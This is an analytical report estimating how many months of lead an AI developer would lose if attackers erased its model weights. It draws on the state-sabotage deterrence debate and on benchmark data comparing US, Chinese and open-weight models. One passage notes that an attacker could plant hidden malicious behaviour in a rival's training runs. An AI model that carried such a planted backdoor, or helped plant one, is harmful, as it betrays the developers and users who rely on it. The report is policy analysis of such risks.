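# How much of its lead an AI developer would lose if its model weights were destroyed

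## What a developer loses with its weights, and who is behind it

A trained AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of many billions of numbers called weights, which its developer produces by running an expensive training process on a very large body of data. The model cannot run without them. Suppose an attacker erases every copy of the weights of a leading laboratory's best model, including the copies used to serve customers, the copies its researchers use, and the backups. The laboratory still has its people, code and chips, so it can train a replacement, but that takes months, and its competitors keep working in the meantime. How much of its lead it loses depends on how long the rebuild takes, who was behind it, how far behind they were, and how fast both sides move while the replacement is in training.

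No frontier developer appears to have reported a loss of this kind, but Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, described a ransomware campaign that deployed malware for destroying AI model files. The campaign is weak evidence about whether anyone could reach every copy at a large laboratory. Weights take up only terabytes, so a careful developer can keep a spare set offline. The scenario in this report therefore assumes that such precautions were missing or failed.

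### Why erasure differs from theft

A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND covers only theft and copying. It doesn't cover availability, the security term for whether owners can still use what they own. But the reason it gives for weights being worth stealing also makes them expensive to lose. Weights combine the compute (the processing power used to train and run models), the data and all the developer's improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

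That asymmetry makes theft attractive. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said in an interview that a thief bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" of expense (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The victim of a theft still has its model. Its service keeps running, its researchers keep using the model, and work on the next one continues from the same place, but the victim is no longer the only one who has the model. Erasure gives nobody a copy, and the owner loses all use of the model, including any help it was giving with the owner's research.

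Stealing a developer's weights and erasing them both narrow its lead. Theft brings only the thief up to the owner's level, while erasure sets the owner back relative to every other laboratory, including those that had no part in the attack. An attacker in third place may therefore help the second-place laboratory more than itself.

Theft and erasure also differ in how long the harm lasts. Asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a newer model comes out, Nevo said that the newer model matters if the worry is competition between countries. It matters much less if the worry is that somebody will use the stolen model to do something terrible, because the stolen model stays just as dangerous after its owner releases a newer one. Erasure creates no such danger, and the owner loses only time and revenue.

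Tampering falls between the two. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over AI sabotage, raises the possibility that an attacker could plant hidden malicious behaviour in a rival developer's training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the developer then could not trust its own models for sensitive work. If the developer also cannot tell whether its backups are clean, it may have to retrain, and would then lose as much time as if the weights had been destroyed.

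### What the developer still has

Erasing the weights leaves most of a developer's other assets intact. The developer still has its staff, training code, training data, chips, older models, and records of which experiments worked and which failed, unless the attacker targeted those too.

The know-how is especially hard to destroy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They note that a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas insights are spread across engineers' hard drives, documents, chat tools and people's heads. They worry that this makes the insights likely to leak. But it also helps a developer that has just lost its weights, since an attacker would have to erase the insights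 from all of those places, including people's heads.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also distinguish weights, which give their holder a capability it can use immediately, from insights, which let their holder build such models repeatedly if it has enough compute, data and engineering talent. A thief may lack these resources, but a developer whose weights were destroyed has them, because it has built such a model before.

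A developer that rebuilds after losing its weights has to pay for the final training run again, but it still owns its hardware and knows how most of its experiments came out. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure it said excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited in the RAND report put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Rebuilding also takes less compute as methods improve. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A developer that kept up with that trend could match a year-old model with roughly a third of the original compute.

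Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that developers' insights are partly embedded in the weights, so an undocumented trick may be lost with them. The loss also depends on which weights the attacker destroys. Developers train a base model first and then improve it with further, usually much cheaper, rounds of training known as post-training. If an attack destroyed the finished model but missed the base model, the developer would have to redo only the post-training. The case considered here is the harsher one, in which the attack destroys both.

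The rebuild time is the number of months from the loss until the developer again has a model at least as capable as the lost one. The lost lead depends partly on the rebuild time, but estimating the rebuild time is a separate problem. Three, six and twelve months serve here as illustrative values. Delaney's forecast also uses six months as a threshold, counting a campaign of sabotage against American AI as having happened only if it causes a delay of at least that long.

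### The proposal behind the question

The question grew out of an argument about deterrence between states. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. They argue that a state in sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that built such a system and lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals will accept neither outcome, so they will disable a project that seems to be heading towards one. Since every government can foresee this, none can expect its own bid to succeed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They list the possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying. Next comes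 covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, spoiling training runs and making chips fail more often. This is followed by open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants and the deletion of code, then missile strikes on the same facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

The ladder does not include erasing weights, though the text around it mentions corrupting them. Erasure would fit best beside deleting code, because the victim would notice either one immediately and neither causes physical destruction. It might well appeal to a government that wanted to slow a rival without firing missiles.

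Whether it would achieve anything is less clear. Delaney points out that the gap in capabilities matters more than reaching a given level a week early, since no country wins outright by getting there first. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China has little to fear. The success of an attack that sets the leader back by six months of work therefore depends on how it changes the gap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes in a footnote that operations less ambitious than stealing weights may still deprive an actor of a substantial portion of its lead. The size of that loss depends on who the actor's competitors are.

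### Three kinds of follower

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer's model has reached at a given date. A fast follower is a developer that matches a past frontier level within months, partly by learning from the developers ahead of it. Three kinds of follower matter here, and the same attack affects the leader's lead over each one differently.

The developers closest behind are rival laboratories in the same country, which hire from the same pool of people and sell to the same customers. They complicate the deterrence argument, which mostly treats countries as single players. Delaney adopts that simplification but acknowledges that in the United States many independent companies make the key decisions about AI. If an attacker erases one American company's best model, the other American companies still have theirs. The company that was attacked may lose first place while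 the United States keeps most of its lead, which is a poor result for a foreign government that took a serious risk.

The next group is developers in a trailing state, which in the literature means China in practice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China "only about six months behind" the United States over 2022–2025. A trailing state can avoid domination by slowing the leader down or by following closely. The better it is at following, the less it needs to slow the leader, and Delaney lists China's confidence in its ability to follow fast as a reason it might not resort to sabotage at all. He adds that China's shortage of compute may keep it from competing even with equally good models. He suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack, because it cannot compete in AI otherwise. But Russia is hardly a close follower, so if it did erase an American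 model, the benefit would go to others who took no part in the attack.

A developer also competes with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), open models that perform comparably to proprietary ones are already available. Nobody can effectively erase such a model once copies are widespread. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model after its public release, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry about terrorists getting hold of dangerous models, regard the spread as irreversible. Everyone in the field can therefore fall back on the best open model. A developer that has lost its own best model can download the open one and use it while it rebuilds.

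### Two opposed intuitions

The followers are only months behind, and people draw opposite conclusions from that.

One conclusion is that a delay of months decides who leads. If the nearest rival was three months behind and the rebuild takes six, the rival seems bound to pass the developer that lost its weights. A twelve-month rebuild would let most of the field pass it. On this view, a developer with a small lead has almost no margin for an accident, and first place may be worth more than the size of the gap suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research could put a country that is months ahead beyond its rivals' reach.

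The other conclusion is that months matter little. Small gaps suggest that the leader knows little that the others don't already know or won't soon learn. According to a Google memo that leaked in 2023, the frontier laboratories had "no moat", which *Sovereign by necessity* interprets as meaning that there is no fundamental reason why one laboratory could not overtake another. If that is right, the leader can easily lose its place, but it can also regain it. A developer that loses its best model falls back into a group that shares most of its knowledge, but it still has its staff, its chips and a full record of how it took the lead. Wildeford and Delaney similarly cite the small gap between the United States and China as a reason to doubt that either will come to dominate the other.

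Part of the disagreement is about whether a lead means rank, as in the first intuition, or capability, as in the second. A developer can drop from first to third in a season and might still be within a few months of the best model. Each intuition also rests on an assumption that could be false. For the first, it is that rivals keep up their normal pace after the leader's model disappears, which is doubtful if they were learning partly from that model. For the second, it is that being a few months behind has no lasting consequences.

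## How many months separate the leader from its followers

Developers report test scores, which don't show how many months a developer will need to catch up with the leader. For example, one model might solve 79% of a set of puzzles and another 46%. Converting that gap into months requires a common scale for all models and a record of how fast the best score on that scale has risen.

### From test scores to months

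The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, provides both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, computes it from results on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A single benchmark isn't enough to compare all models, because strong models get almost everything right on easy benchmarks and weak models get almost everything wrong on hard ones. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, either, so the index uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as an examiner might rank students who sat different exams.

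The units are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. A point means little unless it is compared with the pace of progress. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. Another estimate, which starts in April 2024, is about 15 points a year.

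A follower's gap in months can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. It is counted from the last date when no model had a higher score than the follower's best model has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present score, so estimating it requires a forecast. The usual shortcut is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains per year, which assumes that the follower will improve at the same pace.

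Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. The frontier first passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so the backward-looking lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months. At 14 points a year, the gap of just over five points also comes to 4.4 months. The two measures would always agree if the frontier and the follower both climbed in straight parallel lines, but in practice they often differ.

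### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points between January and late May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It put the lag at four months, but if scores rise by 14 to 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is equivalent to 6.4 to 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with an older frontier model. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index many times on resampled benchmark results. It counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of those re-estimates. A model that is probably somewhat worse can therefore count as level. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

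The rest can come from progress arriving in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0 in a later edition of the index. On 22 April the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.6 points ahead. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. At 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6 went from 6.5 months behind to 9.2 months behind in one day. Its backward-looking lag grew only from 155 days to 156, because that lag is counted from the date in November when the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level.

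Jumps in the frontier can also distort the backward-looking lag. The frontier hardly moved between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it from about 150 to 153. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below that plateau, so its lag at release was 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, scores just above the plateau, so its lag was only five months. The two models' scores differ by less than two points, or about six weeks of normal progress.

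A developer that has lost its weights needs to know how long rivals will take to reach its old level, so the forward-looking lag is the more useful of the two. The shortcut can be checked against history. Going by Epoch AI's scores, Chinese developers had by early August 2026 matched ten of the models that had set records since September 2024. Each match took between 3.8 months (for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 9.4 months (for OpenAI's o3), and the average was 6.5 months. The true average is probably a little higher, because the three newest record-setters were still unmatched. The oldest of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, had gone unmatched for almost five months.

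### Rival laboratories

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn took the highest ECI score, and the median one kept it for 48 days. This doesn't necessarily mean that a leading laboratory's rivals are 48 days behind it.

A model's time at the top can be shorter than its developer's lead, because the developer may overtake its own model. OpenAI did this in eight of the 17 changes of first place, while the other nine moved the lead from one laboratory to another. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period, and its rivals usually needed longer than seven weeks to match it. Google took 3.4 months to pass OpenAI's o1 and the same time to pass GPT-5. Anthropic took 4.1 months to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, but only a month and a half to pass GPT-5.5 Pro.

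Other laboratories took longest to beat o3, at seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three. That difference is far too small for the index to measure reliably. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the index scores don't establish that this model was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower. In September 2026 the two highest scores were 167 and 165. The two-point gap equals about seven weeks of normal progress and is also within the margin of error.

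The top two American laboratories were much closer to each other than to the rest. At the start of August 2026, Anthropic's best score was 162.5 and OpenAI's was 161.7. Google, Meta and xAI were all between 153.9 and 154.6, around seven months behind at the normal pace. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot at 157.3 and Alibaba at 156.4, were ahead of all three. Google's score came from a model released in February, so it may reflect the company's release schedule more than its ability. If Anthropic had lost only Claude Fable 5 that week, OpenAI would have taken first place, but Anthropic would have stayed a close second with Claude Opus 5, at 161.6. If the attack had also destroyed Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8, the next two developers after OpenAI would have been Moonshot and Alibaba.

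### China

Every model that has held the top ECI score since 2023 came from the United States. Through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models for the American government and got a similar answer by a different route. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method comes from the psychology of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

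1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, weighting the five domains equally.

On CAISI's reporting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Among older American models, V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

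By July the leading Chinese model in CAISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. The fall in the overall gap from eight months in spring to six in summer doesn't necessarily mean China was catching up, because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from the second set of tests, and V4 Pro had done badly at it.

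In a later forecast, by contrast, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips.

### Open-weight models

Most of the best open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese developers, so the gap to open models and the gap to China are largely the same. When the leading open model is Chinese, China's lag cannot exceed that of open models, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open one. The average lags of seven months for China and four for open models seem to conflict with this, but they cover different periods, and the four-month figure also depends on the lenient 5% rule. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

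Among individual skills, researchers have measured the gap in cyber most carefully, because anyone can use a dangerous capability in an open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that leading open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. It had previously found a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test.

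The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen were at the level of a technically minded novice, 25 at that of an apprentice, 19 at that of a practitioner, and eight at that of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

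The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The main example, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across some 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, which has little to do with its hacking ability.

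More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of the ECI in October 2026. In September it gave about 7 months on an unusual visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Follower | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
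| Rival laboratories | February 2024 to June 2026 | Time each top model stayed on top, from Epoch AI's scores | Median of 48 days; 17 models |
| Rival laboratories | September 2026 | Two highest ECI scores | 167 and 165, about 7 weeks at normal pace |
| China | 2023 to 2025 | ECI, Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| China (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | About 8 months |
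| China (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | Overall and cyber, CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| China (Kimi K3) | July 2026 | ECI, from Epoch AI's scores | 4.4 months |
| China | November 2026 | Press forecast, Ahmed | Up to 9 months |
| Open weights | January to May 2026 | ECI, Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule; 8 points |
| Open weights | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
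| Open weights | September 2026 | Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Open weights | October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The rows differ in when they measure the lag. CAISI and AISI compare a follower's new model with the older model that most closely matches it, so their figures give the lag around the follower's release, when it is smallest. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 averages the lag over every day in the period, including the weeks when the follower's best model was getting old.

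### How much the tests can be trusted

The measured gap can depend heavily on the test. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3 had beaten both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. Kimi K3 also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, but it was more than four months behind on the ECI.

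A week after Kimi K3's release, the American and British institutes published a joint test of its cyber skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. On a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models did so 20 times on average. The assessment gives no gap in months, and its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is based only on the Chrome benchmark.

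Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The votes are a reasonable measure of which web page people like better, but weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a task that would take an expert 20 hours. The harder tests should count for more in judging who could take over the leader's position at the frontier if its model weights were destroyed.

#### Reasons to think the gaps are larger

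Public benchmarks probably understate how far the followers lag. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found a lag of eight months. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but by 36 points on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another. Training to the public test may not fully explain the difference, because PortBench also leaves stronger models more room to score higher.

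Outsiders, however, cannot check a private test such as PortBench, and in May CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. CAISI also weighted five domains equally, which put half of the total weight across the nine benchmarks on three tests where V4 Pro did badly: PortBench, the only cyber test and the only test of abstract reasoning. A sceptic could fairly point out that an American government body devised two of the three. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out picking unflattering ones afterwards, but it doesn't show that the set was a good one.

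The better defence of CAISI's figure is that the ECI, which a private organisation compiles from a different mix of benchmarks, also puts V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, at 149.2 against 150.0. But the figure doesn't establish that China as a whole was eight months behind, because the ECI ranked Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 above V4 Pro at the time.

The published gap may also be wrong because outsiders can't test models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. An attacker who reached every copy of a laboratory's weights would presumably destroy those models too, so the lead at stake would be the one between unreleased models. Followers may also have unreleased models, so the published gap could be too large or too small, but Epoch AI expects that leaving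 out unreleased models makes it too small.

#### Reasons to think they are smaller

The simplest evidence on this side is a comparison of raw scores. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead had shrunk to 3% by October 2026, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figures come from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A percentage lead on a benchmark doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, though, because a few points can take a long time to gain near the top of a test, where only the hardest questions are left. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

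Better arguments concern how the institutes run their tests. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also tested the capabilities of some American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare raw ability, but paying customers get the versions with safeguards, which may refuse the same cyber tasks.

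One run at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same budget would therefore cover about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for every one with Opus, which might make up for some of the difference in skill on tasks where a single success is enough.

These points suggest shortening some of the lags by perhaps a month, though none of the institutes has estimated the correction. The errors that understate the lag look larger. Switching from Epoch AI's 5% rule to central estimates adds two months, and switching from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks to CAISI's adds six. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put China behind, while commentators kept describing it as catching up. She attributes this impression to selective examples and to strengths, such as China's electricity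 supply, that do little to advance frontier capability. The evidence above suggests a lag of roughly six to eight months for China and for open-weight models in 2026, and of zero to about four months for the closest rival laboratory.

### When the frontier or the scale moves

According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch AI refits all the scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and old scores can change by a few points. Between two editions published in 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7, while Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them grew by about three points, or two and a half months at the normal pace, although neither model had changed.

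Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scores 174 on Globaia's chart, seven points above September's best score. That is half a year of normal progress in about two months, though refitting could account for some of the gain.

A jump like that makes the two kinds of lag differ. Suppose a follower was seven months behind in September by both measures and then kept up its normal pace. In November, its backward-looking lag would still be seven months, because it would be repeating progress the frontier made before the jump. Its forward-looking lag would be about eleven months, the time it would need to reach the leader's new level.

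## How to convert a rebuild delay into lost lead

A developer that spends six months rebuilding a lost model may lose more or less than six months of its lead. Its researchers may keep improving their methods while the replacement trains, making the new model better than the old one, and its followers may speed up or slow down. A simple formula can combine these effects. It was made for this question, is not a published result, and leaves out a good deal.

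### The formula

We can measure every developer's position in months of progress at the frontier's normal pace, with the lost model at zero. A follower seven months behind starts at −7. If the rebuild takes six months, the developer makes no other progress during that time, and the follower keeps advancing at the normal pace, the developer ends up back at zero and the follower reaches −1. The lead has shrunk from seven months to one.

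The developer loses less of its lead if its researchers stay productive during the rebuild. If they make half their normal progress and use it in the replacement, the new model will be three months ahead of the lost one. That puts the developer at +3 and the follower at −1, a lead of four months.

In symbols, G is the lead before the attack and R is the rebuild time, both in months. The retained progress, k, is the share of its normal progress that the developer still makes during the rebuild, from 0 to 1. The follower's pace, q, is 1 if the follower keeps up its normal speed, which the formula takes to be the same as the frontier's. At the end of the rebuild the developer stands at kR and the follower at −G + qR, so the new lead is

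kR − (−G + qR) = G − (q − k)R.

The developer has therefore lost (q − k)R months of lead. G doesn't appear in that expression, so a developer with a long lead and a developer with a short one lose the same number of months from the same attack. The size of the lead only determines whether the developer is still in front afterwards. If q is greater than k, the developer loses first place when

R > G / (q − k).

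If q equals k, both sides move at the same speed and the lead doesn't change, however long the rebuild takes. If q is smaller than k, the lead grows. That could happen if the follower had been getting most of its progress from the model that the attack destroyed.

| Lead before (G) | Rebuild time (R) | Follower's pace (q) | Retained progress (k) | Lead after | Longest rebuild that keeps first place |
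|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 | 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 | 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 1 | 0.5 | 1 month | 14 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 | 0 | 4 months behind | 2 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 | 0.5 | 1 month behind | 4 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 months | No limit |

Chinese developers have trailed by about seven months on average, and a two-month gap is within the range for the closest rival laboratory. A six-month rebuild can therefore leave an American developer ahead of Chinese developers but behind its closest rival.

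The developer has some choice over R and k. It could rebuild a copy of the lost model in four months, with no improvements, and lose four months of lead. Or it could spend six months on a replacement that includes half the progress it would normally make in that time, and lose only three. But the slower option leaves it without a frontier model for two months longer, and a company that is losing customers may not be willing to wait.

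The break-even condition also appears in the debate about slowing AI development on purpose. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. If they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. A developer that spends a year at half speed loses six months of lead, whether the cause is an agreement or an attack. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. For a given slowdown or rebuild, the lead has to be longer than (q − k)R.

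### The months without the model

Unlike a company that slows down by choice, a company that has lost its weights can't go on using its best model. It has to manage with whatever survived, or with a model it can borrow, until the replacement is ready. This temporary loss of lead is separate from the lasting loss that the formula measures, and it's often larger.

A developer slips down the rankings between releases even if it loses nothing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. The index ranks models rather than companies, so Moonshot itself fell only from third to fifth if those four companies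 made all eight of the models above Kimi K3. Moonshot was also still doing research, and by late November it had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Ahmed describes as the leading Chinese model.

A developer that loses its weights drops below its old level, and its rivals keep advancing while it rebuilds. Suppose it has lost all its recent models and downloads the best open-weight model, which is seven months behind the one it lost. Its closest rival was two months behind. The rebuild takes six months, during which the developer makes half its normal progress and everyone else keeps their normal pace. The numbers below are positions in months, with the lost model at zero.

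| Time | Best model the developer can use | Rival laboratory | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| Just after the attack | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Three months later | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| Just before the rebuild ends | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| Replacement ready | +3 | +4 | −1 |

For six months the developer is five months behind its rival and has no lead over the open-weight developers. When the replacement arrives, it is one month behind the rival and four months ahead of the open models. The lasting loss is three months, though someone who looked only at those six months would conclude that the attack had wiped out the whole lead.

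The developer keeps up with the open-weight developers by downloading each new model they release, though licences may limit this. Epoch AI marks some open-weight models in its data as restricted or non-commercial.

The fall is much smaller if one of the developer's own good models survives. If Anthropic had lost only Claude Fable 5 in early August 2026, it would have dropped back to Claude Opus 5, a loss of three weeks of normal progress. But the surviving model would stay the same while open models improved. An open model that starts seven months behind the lost one and improves at the normal pace would overtake Anthropic's surviving model after a little over six months. The developer therefore wouldn't need to switch to the open model during a six-month rebuild, but might want to about halfway through a twelve-month one.

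The temporary fall can also add to the lasting loss. If researchers relied on the lost model to write code and run experiments, they will get less done with a worse one, which lowers k. The formula includes this effect if the estimate of k allows for it. Customers who leave during the rebuild may also not return, leaving the developer less money for chips. The formula leaves out any harm to the business that continues after the rebuild.

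"Lasting" here means that the loss persists if both sides then return to the same speed. The developer can still regain the lost months by progressing faster than the follower. At 20% faster, regaining six months takes two and a half years.

### From one laboratory to a country

A country's lead over a foreign follower is the lead of its best laboratory. Suppose a country has two laboratories, one seven months ahead of the follower and the other 5.3 months ahead. The 1.7-month difference corresponds to about the two-point gap at the top of the ECI in September 2026.

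Suppose an attack destroys only the first laboratory's weights, the rebuild takes six months, k is 0 and q is 1. The first laboratory's lead falls to one month. The second laboratory had no part in this and is still 5.3 months ahead, so the national lead falls by only 1.7 months. It can't fall further however long the rebuild takes, provided the second laboratory keeps up its normal pace. If G₁ and G₂ are the two laboratories' leads over the follower, the national loss after the rebuild is whichever of these is smaller:

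(q − k)R or G₁ − G₂.

If the rebuild took one month, for example, the first laboratory would return with a six-month lead, and the country would have lost only one month of its lead. But during the rebuild, the national lead would have been 5.3 months, because the second laboratory's model would have been the best in the country.

If the attack destroys both laboratories' weights, the second laboratory can no longer preserve part of the national lead. After the same six-month rebuild, the first laboratory is one month ahead of the follower and the second is 0.7 months behind the follower. The national lead therefore falls by the full six months, about three and a half times as much as if the attack had destroyed only the first laboratory's weights.

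Having several laboratories protects a country more if they are close in capability. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has the advantage, because dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One Chinese model, LongCat 2.0 from the food-delivery company Meituan, reached the top three by usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter in the month of its release. Gul concludes that China has "no single point of failure" and would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies did badly.

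The ECI scores from early August 2026 support part of this. If Anthropic had lost all its models, the United States' lead over Moonshot would have fallen from 4.4 months to about 3.8, with OpenAI in front. If Moonshot had dropped out instead, Alibaba would have taken its place, and China would have fallen back by less than a month. Neither country was therefore much more exposed than the other to the loss of a single laboratory.

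An attack on two laboratories would have left the United States in a much weaker position. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the best American model would have been about 2.3 months behind Moonshot's. If Anthropic had made no progress during a six-month rebuild, it would have come back 1.6 months behind Moonshot. If it had made half its normal progress, it would have come back 1.4 months ahead. Gul's figure of dozens of companies may overstate how many replacements China has, because Meituan's popularity on a marketplace doesn't show that it could take over at the frontier. But many of China's best models are open-weight, so an American government retaliating in kind could destroy only the weights that Chinese developers had not yet released.

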